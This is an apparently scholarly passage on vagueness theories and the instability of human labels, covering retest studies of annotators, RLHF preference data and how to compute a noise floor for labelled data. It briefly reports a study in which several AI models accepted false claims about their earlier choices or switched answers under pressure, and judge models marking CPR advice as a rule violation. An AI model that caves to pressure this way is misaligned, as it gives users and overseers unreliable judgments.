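Failing to find a sharp boundary for a word doesn't prove that it has none, though many philosophers find it incredible that our loose use of a word could fix one exactly. Baumgaertner's *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals* shows this with a model of how a mind might store a category. In a simple example, the model has stored people aged 40, 47 and 50 as middle-aged. It accepts anyone up to five years younger than the youngest or older than the oldest, so its range is 35 to 55. When it classifies someone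 aged 53 as middle-aged, it stores that case too, and the range becomes 35 to 58. A person who classified this way would have a sharp boundary at every moment, but the questions used to find it could move it.

This is a good reply to the claim that we would have noticed a sharp boundary, but it gives less support to the claim that a changed answer is wrong. The example system would reject a 56-year-old before classifying the 53-year-old and accept the same 56-year-old afterwards, and both answers would match its boundary at the time. The simple rule also makes a category grow as one moves along a series, so people following it would switch late, but people shown a complete run of colours switch early. Baumgaertner allows for a competing category that takes cases away, so a fuller version of the rule might avoid this problem.

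The retests are compatible with a fixed hidden boundary, because people who had to guess where it was would disagree with each other and change their answers on the middle cases, much as they do in the retests. But we can't tell from the labels where the boundary is. If there is one and 70% of people call a man tall, either 30% or 70% of the labels are wrong. The majority may be wrong if usage fixes the boundary in a way nobody can predict.

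### If there is no definite answer

Supervaluationists say that our use of "tall" allows several sharp thresholds. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable threshold, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the acceptable thresholds run from 178 to 184 cm, a man of 190 cm is tall and one of 170 cm isn't, but "tall" is neither true nor false of a man of 180 cm.

This fits the experience of labelling a borderline case, where neither answer seems clearly right. It also keeps much of ordinary logic. For example, "He is tall or he isn't" is true, because it holds wherever one sets the threshold for "tall".

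By the same reasoning, either March's answer or April's is wrong, whichever acceptable threshold one picks. A supervaluationist should therefore agree that one of the two is wrong but deny that there is a definite fact about which. This is odd, and critics make a similar complaint about ordered series, where supervaluationists accept that there is a last tall man but deny that any particular man is the last. A supervaluationist can reply that "one of them is wrong" means only that the answers conflict, and that neither answer alone is a definite mistake.

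The view is more useful for labels that conflict within a session. If a person says that a 180 cm man is tall and then, by the same standard, that a 182 cm man is not, at least one of the labels is wrong wherever the threshold lies. A tester can count such reversals without knowing where the boundary is. Epistemicists can also accept this test, and so can most people who think the standard shifts, as long as the two men appear together.

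It is hard to tell from labels where the borderline region begins. If 5% of people say that an item isn't a vegetable, they may have a stricter but acceptable threshold for what counts as one, or they may have clicked the wrong button. Asking them again doesn't settle this, because people also change some of their answers about clear cases.

### If both answers can be right

Contextualists think that what a vague word applies to shifts with the situation, much as "tomorrow" picks out a different day depending on when it is said. Hans Kamp attributes the shift to what speakers have already committed themselves to in the conversation, while Delia Graff Fara attributes it to their interests, so that a dandelion can be a weed to a gardener and a crop to a farmer.

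Raffman's early version ties a word's application most closely to the individual. Åkerman (2013) explains in *Forced-march Sorites arguments and linguistic competence* that, on this version, a borderline item falls under a word for a person at a given moment if that person is then disposed to apply the word. The answers in March and April therefore don't conflict, just as two people don't contradict each other when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". In later work, Raffman calls the changes permissible variation, meaning that a vague word can be applied in several equally competent ways.

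The best argument for this view is that the people who change their answers know the language. In the colour experiments, they could see the patches, nobody had misled them, and, as Raffman stresses, only the order had changed. If the words had fixed boundaries, these speakers would regularly misapply some of their most common words. It seems more natural to say that they made no error.

Åkerman accepts that they did nothing wrong but denies that their answers must therefore be true. Åkerman borrows Rosanna Keefe's comparison with a contest to guess the weight of a giant pumpkin. A guess of 453 pounds is a proper entry even if the pumpkin weighs 460. Similarly, an assistant who has to put every can of paint on a shelf marked "red" or one marked "orange" can do the job well without knowing what colour the middle shades really are. We learn vague words from clear examples, and Åkerman sees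 no reason why that training should make us reliable about unclear ones.

This reply works against the attempt to prove that variation is permissible from changed answers alone, because people would change their answers whichever of these views were true. It doesn't show that the view that variation is permissible is false. That view also doesn't make every label correct, since Raffman allows for mistakes due to bad lighting, wrong information or a lapse in attention.

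The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a different objection. Someone who says that a ferry is seaworthy and then learns that it is a borderline case ought to become less sure. This is hard to explain if both answers are allowed, because someone who writes "judgment" has no reason to take it back on learning that "judgement" is also allowed.

People's lower confidence in minority answers is only weak support for this objection, because it need not be doubt about a fact. Koriat has found similar patterns for personal preferences, where people can hesitate without thinking that there is a correct answer to discover. Hampton also describes a study in which Charles Kalish asked people whether category membership was a matter of fact or of opinion, and found no clear evidence that they treated categories of living things or man-made objects as governed by rules. Showing people their own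 two answers and asking whether one was a mistake would help show whether labellers think they are reporting a fact or making a choice, though it would not settle what is true.

### Calling the variation noise

"Noise" can mean error around a true value, as when bathroom scales give slightly different weights for the same person. It can also mean variation that one can't predict from the item. Only the first meaning assumes a correct answer. The second is enough for a noise floor, because a fixed answer for an item differs from the minority labels whether those labels are false, neither true nor false, or true for the people who gave them.

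Theories of vagueness matter when someone uses the labels to decide what is correct. Replacing minority labels with the majority answer is a convention for reaching a decision. Calling it error correction requires a reason to think the majority is right, and a retest doesn't provide one. On a supervaluationist or permissive view, the replacement also removes the evidence that the case was borderline.

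A change of criterion is the kind of change least accurately described as noise. If people change their answers about whether chess is a sport because "sport" sometimes means competition to them and sometimes effort, the rule has two readings. Whoever wrote it can fix that by choosing one, but reporting these changes together with wavering on individual items would hide the problem.

The purpose of a rule can also make one answer better than another, even if the meaning of the word doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hrafn Asgeirsson distinguishes between whether a borderline case is drunk driving and whether a court should count it as drunk driving. A judge may be no better than anyone else at answering the first question, but someone who knows what the lawmakers wanted may be better at answering the second. The food agency could likewise ask whether its quality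 checks should cover parsley, rather than whether parsley is a vegetable. A panel member who changed their answer about the checks might have made an ordinary mistake the first time, for example about how growers handle parsley.

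## Repeat labelling in AI training and evaluation

AI developers collect many human labels but rarely check whether the same people would give the same labels again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Of the 56, more than half were about machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 gave too little detail to work out the time between rounds, and most of the others repeated the items within one session, when people could easily remember their answers.

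In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that teams still judge quality mainly by agreement between annotators, although annotators can also agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way.

### Retests of text labels

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own retest, in which they asked paid online workers in the United States to label 50 texts from each of four datasets, then label them again two weeks later. Of the 30 workers who started, 16 finished both rounds for all four datasets.

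| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats their label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The overall change rate was about 26%, more than twice the 12% from 1978. But the researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed on, so the figure applies to borderline texts, not whole datasets.

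The 16 workers disagreed with each other 33% of the time. Inconsistency with their own earlier labels, at the rate seen in the retest, would account for about three-quarters of that, and the rest reflects consistent differences between people. Those differences were largest when workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and much smaller when they judged offensive language. With so few people and texts, that ranking could easily change in a larger study.

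The same experiment tested the researchers' scheme for telling whether labels differ because people have different perspectives or because the text is ambiguous. Two experts marked each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They barely agreed on two of the four tasks, with Cohen's kappas of 0.11 and 0.02, and their marks did not explain which texts got stable labels. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme identifies why a particular text gets different labels.

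In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked German speakers fluent in English whether 96 texts were hateful, then asked them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check repeated 74.5% of their labels (kappa 0.49), while two different people agreed 64.2% of the time. Half of the texts were shown in the other language in the second round, but people were slightly more consistent on those than on the texts that stayed in the same language.

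The most consistent person repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent only 20.0%. Random wavering can't explain the lower figure, because someone who tossed a coin for every text would repeat about half of their labels. A large shift in threshold between rounds could explain it. Someone who called nearly everything hateful in one round and only the worst texts in the other would still have passed the attention checks, which were all clear examples of hate. Without the least consistent person, the average would be about 77%.

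As one would expect, the majority label was more stable than individuals' labels, but it still changed for nearly 12% of the texts, even with 22 people voting.

Longer intervals also give people time to learn. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares each annotator's labels for the same texts before and after a long project on recognising techniques of social influence. Labels can change between the two rounds because annotators have learned or because they label inconsistently. A comparison group that labelled the same texts twice without doing the project in between would help to separate these two causes.

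*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* describes a recheck of disputed labels, in which two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, from 0 to 100, four months after first scoring them. The annotators' second-round scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own first-round scores (0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other).

The choice of texts probably explains this. The researchers had picked 220 of the 250 because one annotator's score was more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. This selected for unusual first scores. The second scores were not selected this way, so agreement could return to about its usual level, which was 0.63 for these two annotators across all 1,000 texts in the dataset. When only disputed labels are rechecked, annotators are likely to converge even if nobody has learned anything.

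### Preferences between two responses

Many of the labels that developers use to train chatbots are comparisons rather than categories. People read two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

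A shifting threshold matters much less when people choose the better of two responses than when they judge whether a response belongs to a category. Someone who decides whether a response is rude compares it with a threshold, so a stricter mood can change the answer. When they choose the ruder of two responses, the same mood makes both seem ruder and doesn't change which one they choose. A change of criterion can still reverse the choice. Suppose response A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, while response B scores 5 and 8. A person who judges by accuracy prefers A however strict they are, but will prefer B if they judge by warmth the next day.

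The hard cases are different too. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are how good the two responses seem. This is the curve from the threshold model, with the other response in place of the threshold. Two excellent responses can be as hard to choose between as two terrible ones, even though nobody would hesitate to call the first two helpful and the other two unhelpful. A change rate for preferences therefore depends on how the developer pairs the responses, and it says little about how often people would change a category label.

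*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of people's preferences between two responses to one of their own past requests. The same model wrote both responses, but it had access to personal information about the user for only one of them. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Comparisons | Preferred the same response again |
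|---|---|---|
| One response is slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| One response is much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Both groups | 75 | 68.0% |

The 32% of preferences that people did not repeat may include changes to a tie as well as reversals, because people could also answer that the two responses were about the same. Ties made up about 18% of the judgments that the researchers kept in the main study.

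The retest is also very small, with only 75 comparisons. If these were all independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure would be about 57% to 77%. The interval should be wider because each person contributed several comparisons. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance, although it fits the finding from Haifa that people repeat confident answers more often.

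Because the slight preferences were less consistent, the researchers tested their reward model only on the strong ones, and it predicted 72.8% of these correctly. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the close calls, so the model would probably do worse on preferences in general.

### Accidental repeats

Even without a planned retest, researchers can sometimes find cases where one person judged nearly the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in two public datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 similar pairs. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, this happened in 240 of 673 pairs.

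The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because it comes from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers thought four of them deserved different scores. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 12.5% of the answers differed by 16 to 30 points and another 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding the boron controls in a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request that was just as dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues think this person responded to the wording, but someone who knows little about reactors might have missed the danger in one of the requests.

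PRISM also contains exact repeats. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion to report, and 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot.

We can't calculate a change rate from these numbers because the researchers selected cases in which the score had changed. The diagnosis is also partly circular. They treated changed scores for trivial exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that a greeting gives people nothing to have an opinion about. But a person may have had a real opinion that one greeting was dull compared with others they had just read.

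When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers take as evidence that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient.

The scale could produce part of that link. Someone who gives almost every request a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency may therefore select severe annotators as well as careful ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and the changed verdicts alone don't show that the remaining labels are better.

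### Swapped choices and tired raters

Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested whether people notice when their choice has been switched. Fifty online workers chose the better of two chatbot responses and then explained each choice on a separate page. On four of those pages, Wu showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. People noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a similar detection rate.

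In one case, a participant chose a response that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus over one that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. When Wu presented the rejected response as the participant's choice, the participant praised it for giving specific and accurate information.

This experiment does not measure how often people change their choices, because nobody chose between the same two responses twice. People who missed a swap might well make their original choice again if they saw both responses side by side. They also had little reason to distrust a page that told them what they had selected. The experiment is more informative about explanations. If people can fluently defend a choice they never made, a written reason next to a label is weak evidence that the labeller would give the same label again.

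Wu also trained reward models on an existing set of preferences after swapping some of the labels. Swapping the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the models' ability to separate good responses from bad ones, while swapping the clearest 30% did much less harm. People are also most likely to waver on close calls, but this should do less damage than Wu's swaps. People who are evenly split on a pair choose each response half the time, so their labels tend to cancel out, whereas swapped labels consistently favour the wrong response.

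Other influences may affect many labellers at once. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use "rater state" to mean a person's emotions, attention and self-regulation while labelling. They suggest that stressful or distressing work could gradually change which responses people prefer. Labellers who work under the same conditions might then all shift in the same direction.

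Suppose 60% of rested people prefer the blunter of two responses but only 40% of exhausted people do. If exhausted people supply 70% of the labels, the blunter response gets 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%, and the majority prefers the other one. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of that 46%. A retest might also miss the problem, because people would be just as exhausted the second time.

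To detect such an effect, an investigator would have to show the same pairs to the same people both when they are rested and when they are tired, with half the people starting in each state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and make testable predictions, but they have no retest data. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from people comparing chatbot responses. Rater state is a plausible cause of changed preferences, but nobody knows how large its effect is.

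### Why some ratings barely move

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) seems to show much greater stability. Eight people rated pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale for similarity overall, in meaning, and in form, which includes layout and sentence structure. Some pairs came up again later with the two responses in reverse order, which gave 24 repeat ratings of each kind. None of them differed from the original rating by more than one point.

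Much of the contrast with the other retests comes from how each one defines a change. People gave exactly the same rating in 16 of the 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, or 67% to 79% of the time. That is close to the rates at which online workers repeated their labels for offensive or hateful text. If a developer counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "similar" and the rest as "not similar", every move between 3 and 4 would change the label, but a move from 1 to 2 would not. With only 24 ratings of each kind, the true share of larger moves could still be as high as about 12%.

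Consistency also depends on the items chosen. Qiu and colleagues chose pairs from across the range of similarity, so many were probably not close to a cut-off, while Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts that people had already disagreed about.

The question annotators are asked also matters. They agreed with each other much more about form than about meaning, probably because anyone can see whether a response is a bulleted list. But they repeated their own ratings of meaning at least as often as their ratings of form. People can disagree about what makes two texts mean the same thing while each applies their own view consistently, so low agreement between people is a poor reason to assume that each person's ratings are unstable.

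Experience and supervision may help too. In a study of abusive language that the 2023 hate-speech paper cites, closely supervised experts reached a kappa of 0.89 with their own earlier labels, compared with 0.49 for the online workers. But the texts and instructions also differed. Each of these comparisons changes more than one thing at once, so they can suggest what makes a task stable but can't establish how much each factor contributes.

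### Models as labellers

Developers also use AI models as labellers, partly because models tend to give the same label when they repeat a judgment. Shvets compared models with a human reader on a task that has no correct answer. The reader, who had also designed the labelling scheme, divided translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The reader did this three times for each myth, and three models did it ten times each.

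The reader put the boundaries between segments in much the same places each time, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the myth. The reader's labels were far less consistent, with kappas from 0.17 to 0.29, compared with 0.50 to 0.85 for the models. In two of the myths, the reader often started the same function one step earlier or later than before.

All of the human results come from one person, so they can't show how expert readers behave in general. The scheme also listed the seven functions by name only, so the low kappas may reflect the vagueness of those names more than anything about human readers.

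The intervals also differed greatly, with the reader's rounds five weeks to ten months apart and the models' runs almost immediately after one another. A person who relabelled the myths the same afternoon would probably match more of their earlier labels, and a model might match fewer if its developer updated it between runs. Shvets therefore treats the comparison between the reader and the models as qualitative.

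Shvets argues that timing can't explain why the reader's boundaries were more consistent than the labels, since both came from the same rounds. That seems too strong. If people remember where a passage ends for longer than they remember what they called it, a longer interval between rounds would widen the difference in consistency. A retest after a few days would help settle this.

Shvets also proposes using the gap to detect model-written annotations passed off as human, because the models showed no consistent gap. But on one myth, the gap for Google's Gemini was almost as large as the reader's (0.291 compared with 0.298). A person working from clear definitions might also have little or no gap. The method would need to be tested on many more readers before anyone could use it to accuse an annotator of cheating.

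A model's repeatability doesn't show that its labels are right. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of giving the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question each time. It will repeat its answer with a probability of 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, the same as a model with a 95% chance of being right. Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability, whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, whether it is correct. Ten runs of one model share the same training, so an error in how the model applies a rule is likely to appear in all ten.

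Models can also give the same label across fresh sessions but change it within a conversation in response to remarks that contain no new information about the item. Wu asked fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between two responses and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu stated their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the median model switched about 91% of the time.

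### Published rules for model behaviour

Some AI companies publish rules for their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Content policies set similar rules for particular kinds of harm. People can label responses as following or breaking these rules, but there appears to be no published retest in which the same people applied any of these documents to the same responses twice. The available evidence comes from single rounds of labelling, and some of it concerns only models.

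*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tested the long rule documents that Cisco uses to label harmful content, such as one of over 300 lines for harassment. Three people applied the rules to 392 conversations and disagreed on 30.1% of them for non-violent crime, 4.3% for harassment and 2.3% for hate speech. When three people split over a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so the average pair disagreed on about 20%, 3% and 1.5% of the conversations.

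The two lower figures are probably low largely because many of the cases were easy. The conversations came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that has no category for hate speech. The figure for non-violent crime is more worrying because the annotators had detailed written rules. Berlin and Swanda found that some annotators put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without asking whether it also counted as non-violent crime. Others flagged anything that looked harmful, including death threats with no identifiable target, without working through the conditions in the rules. Retesting the same annotators would show whether they always do this or sometimes follow the rules and sometimes their own idea of harm.

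People can agree well on a narrower question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI, six people judged whether 90 chatbot responses broke one rule, with two people labelling each response. The two labels matched for 88.9% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.76.

Models can also judge responses, as in two studies that covered OpenAI's Model Spec. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether responses complied with rules from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave the models one rule at a time, with examples of other responses that follow and break it.

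An example from Ahmed and colleagues shows how a single rule can support two readings. The rule tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. The judge models marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Someone who reads the rule literally would agree, but someone who goes by its purpose would not. A labeller who switched readings between rounds would be changing their criterion.

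Zhang, Sleight and colleagues asked three models whether responses complied with the whole Model Spec (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025). Any two models agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the spec's principles. The researchers had designed the requests to bring values into conflict, so the 70% figure applies to hard cases, and it can't be used to estimate how often people would agree with each other.

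| Rules | Labellers | Two labellers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's rules on hate speech | Three people | About 98% |
| Cisco's rules on harassment | Three people | About 97% |
| One rule at a time, in *EUDAIMONIA* | Six people, in pairs | 89% |
| Cisco's rules on non-violent crime | Three people | About 80% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Three models | About 70% |

People disagree with themselves no more often than with each other unless something shifts between the rounds. Going by these single rounds, a retest of the same people and items should therefore find a change rate of no more than about 20% for Cisco's rules on non-violent crime. In the retests of disputed and hateful texts, the change rate was 71% to 78% of the disagreement between two people, and the same ratio here would give a change rate of 14% to 16%. This is only a rough guess, because people working from a document of several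 hundred lines may keep to one reading of the rule, or may have so much to remember that they apply different parts of it each time.

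## Calculating the noise floor of a labelled specification

If people change 16% of their labels when asked again, the best possible program would match between 84% and about 91% of their labels. A program that copies each person's earlier labels would match 84%. A program that gives each item the person's most frequent label can do better, because the earlier label was sometimes the unusual one.

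### From a change rate to a range for the floor

Suppose a person says "yes" to an item with probability *p* each time, independently of their other answers. A fixed answer of "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and a fixed answer of "no" is wrong with probability *p*. The better of the two is wrong at the rate

*e* = min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

The chance of a changed answer, 2*p*(1 − *p*), equals 2*e*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate of the best fixed answer. For an item that gets "yes" 90% of the time, the best fixed answer is "yes", which is wrong 10% of the time, and the chance of a changed answer is 18%.

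For a whole list, the noise floor *R* is the average of *e*, and the change rate *D* is the average of 2*e*(1 − *e*). A retest measures only *D*, and two lists with the same *D* can have different floors. But the floor must lie within the range

(1 − √(1 − 2*D*)) / 2 ≤ *R* ≤ *D*.

The upper end holds because *e* is never more than one half. That makes 2(1 − *e*) at least 1, so 2*e*(1 − *e*) is at least *e* for every item. The same holds for the averages, so *D* is at least *R*. The two are equal if every item is either certain (*e* = 0) or a coin-flip (*e* = 1/2).

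The lower end comes from writing *D* as twice the average of *e* minus twice the average of *e*². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so *D* is at most 2*R* − 2*R*². Solving for *R* gives the lower end of the range. *R* equals this lower end if every item has the same *e*.

When several people label the list, each person has a separate *e* for each item. *R* is then the floor for answers tailored to each person, and a single answer for everyone cannot do better.

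None of the retests published this range, which is calculated from their change rates using an old inequality. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives a short proof of this inequality for a program that classifies each new item by copying the label of the most similar item it has seen. With enough examples, the program is in effect predicting an item's label from the label of a practically identical item. Its error rate therefore approaches the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most twice the error rate of the best possible program. The same reasoning applies to predicting a person's labels from their own earlier ones.

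The formula needs raw change rates, not kappa. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) presents software that measures each annotator's agreement with themselves on items they labelled twice. By default, the software uses a chance-corrected measure, so the user would have to count the changed labels separately.

### Floors for the retests

| Labels | Change rate | Floor | Highest possible match |
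|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) | 10% | 5.3% to 10% | 90% to 94.7% |
| McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) | 12% | 6.4% to 12% | 88% to 93.6% |
| Leuven students, ordinary categories | 16% | 8.8% to 16% | 84% to 91.2% |
| Leuven students, ad hoc categories | 19% | 10.6% to 19% | 81% to 89.4% |
| An invented test set of hard cases | 40% | 28% to 40% | 60% to 72% |

The two ends of the 1978 range correspond to very different lists of questions. The floor would be 12% if 24% of the questions were coin-flips for the student answering them and the student always answered the rest the same way. It would be 6.4% if every student gave their usual answer 93.6% of the time on every question, whether it was about chairs or bookends. Neither case is realistic, and the second is plainly wrong, because the changed answers were concentrated on the borderline items.

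The threshold model gives a more plausible figure. If items are spread evenly and widely on both sides of a person's threshold, the floor is about 0.7 times the change rate, however steep the curve is. That would put the 1978 floor at about 8% and the Leuven floor for ordinary categories at about 11%. This shortcut doesn't work for a test set of hard cases, where all the items are close to the threshold.

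Knowing which items changed labels narrows the range for the noise floor without any model. If the 12 changed labels in a list of 100 all fall among 30 borderline items, those 30 have a change rate of 40% and a floor between 28% and 40%. The other 70 items add nothing to the floor, so the floor for the whole list is between 8.3% and 12%, compared with 6.4% to 12% when the locations of the changes are unknown.

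The Leuven students could also answer "unknown". With three possible answers, the upper end of the range stays the same, but the lower end for a 16% change rate drops slightly, to 8.5%.

### Wavering and stable differences between people

In 1978, 17% of answers differed from the most common answer for the item, so giving everyone the best single answer would have been wrong 17% of the time. Answers tailored to each student would have been wrong 6.4% to 12% of the time, or roughly 5 to 11 points less often. The difference comes from students who reliably preferred the less common answer. A program could avoid those errors if it could identify the student, but it couldn't avoid the rest.

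Verheyen and colleagues give a nonmodal rate of 19% for the study by Hampton, Dubois and Yeh. With a change rate of only 10%, stable differences account for 9 to 14 of those 19 points, or about half to three-quarters.

These figures count only differences that affect the best answer. If one person calls parsley a vegetable 60% of the time and another 95% of the time, "yes" is still the best answer for both.

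*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes disagreement deconvolution, a method by Gordon and colleagues that removes the effect of annotators' wavering from a program's score. It treats each annotator's stable opinion as the correct answer for that annotator. The program still loses points when annotators hold different views.

Some people may also be much less consistent than others. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. In the researchers' model, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own earlier work, but one person might reject 2% and another 21%. This range is very rough because it is estimated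 from only four people.

Rejecting an explanation is not the same as changing a label, so 7% is not a rate of label changes. But if people differ this much in how often they waver, the floor must be above the lower end of its range, because it would be at the lower end only if everyone wavered equally often.

### Adding an order effect

In the colour experiment, the boundary moved by 4% to 7% of the range when the series changed direction. If a list's items are evenly spaced across the range and each person's boundary is otherwise sharp, 4% to 7% of the items change label with the direction. If half of the new labels come from each direction, any fixed answer to one of these items disagrees with half of its new labels, so the order effect alone produces a noise floor of 2% to 3.5%.

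The error from order effects can't simply be added to the noise floor from other causes, because both affect the items near the boundary. Suppose people's thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two steps in a series of 15. If everyone sees the series in the same direction, the best single answer for each item differs from about 11% of the labels. If the boundaries for the two directions are one step apart, mixing the directions raises that figure by only about a third of a percentage point, because people already disagreed so much about the middle items that order could add little more disagreement.

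Collecting every label in the same direction removes the order effect from the noise floor, but the order still affects the answers. With sharp boundaries, a list fitted to labels from one direction would miss 4% to 7% of the labels from the other.

### When the assumptions fail

If people remember and repeat some of their answers, the measured change rate is too low, and so is the calculated floor. Suppose the true rate is 20% but memory lowers the measured rate to 15%. The calculation then gives a range of 8.2% to 15%, when it should be 11.3% to 20%.

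Real changes of mind have the opposite effect. Someone who permanently decides that olives are fruit adds to the change rate, but a fixed answer of "yes" will match all their future labels. If people like this account for 4 percentage points of a 12% change rate, the range should be calculated from the remaining 8%, which gives 4.2% to 8%.

If someone changes their criterion for a whole session, the labels that depend on it change together. For example, a person might decide which of the six activities from football to sunbathing are sports by competition in half of their sessions and by physical effort in the other half. Four of the six labels depend on the criterion. Any fixed answers to those four will disagree with the person half the time in the long run, so the floor is 33%, the same as if the person tossed a coin for each of the four.

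A list that follows competition would match 100% of the labels in one session and only 33% in another. With four independent coin tosses, each of those scores would come up only about 6% of the time. The noise floor is still correct on average, but a confidence interval that treats the labels as independent will be much too narrow. More items from the same session won't fix this, so the investigator needs more people and more sessions.

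### Single labels and averages

Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of a proportion, but it does not lower the noise floor, which limits agreement with single labels. If the food agency collects 1,000 labels for parsley and 70% are "covered", the true share is probably within 3 points of that figure. The next person asked will still say "not covered" about 30% of the time, so no fixed answer can match more than about 70% of single labels.

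Averaging several ratings of each item can greatly raise the highest correlation a model can have with them. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in 494 images, and a single rating had an estimated reliability of only 0.138. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is 0.37 for single ratings. For the averages in the study, the limit was 0.737, about what seven ratings per image would give, and with 64 ratings per image it would be about 0.95.

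Each person's ratings contain individual noise, so a model can follow the group's average more closely than any individual does. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore distinguishes two ceilings: the correlation between a typical person and the average of everyone else, and the higher correlation that an ideal model with no noise of its own could reach.

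Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that developers should compare a program's output with the spread of human labels as well as with a single correct answer. A program that answers "70% covered" for parsley could then get full credit if 70% of people label it covered. This better tests whether a program understands how people use a word. But the agency either sends an inspector to check the parsley or doesn't, so somebody still has to turn the 70% into a yes or no.

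### Published noise ceilings

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimated the floor directly from many people's labels. They calculated the share of each item's labels that were in the minority, then averaged across items. For pictures of clothing divided into two groups, they estimated a floor of 3.5%, while an image classifier had an error rate of 3.9%.

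They also found classifiers whose error rates seemed to fall below the floor. On a well-known set of small photographs, the best classifier made fewer errors than the estimated minimum. Its errors had been counted against the original labels, which people had chosen with the help of search terms. The floor had been estimated from new labels, supplied by about 50 people per photograph who saw only a tiny, blurry version. When the researchers scored the classifier against labels drawn from the new set, its error rate was the same as the floor or slightly higher. A floor therefore applies only to labels from people who see the same material and follow the same procedure.

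Ishida and colleagues also calculated floors of 6.8% to 9.6% for decisions to accept or reject papers at a machine-learning conference. These estimates are less convincing because the researchers had no repeated decisions. They assumed that the organisers in effect chose at random, with odds set by the reviewers' scores. If the organisers also relied on things the scores didn't capture, their decisions would be more predictable than these estimates imply.

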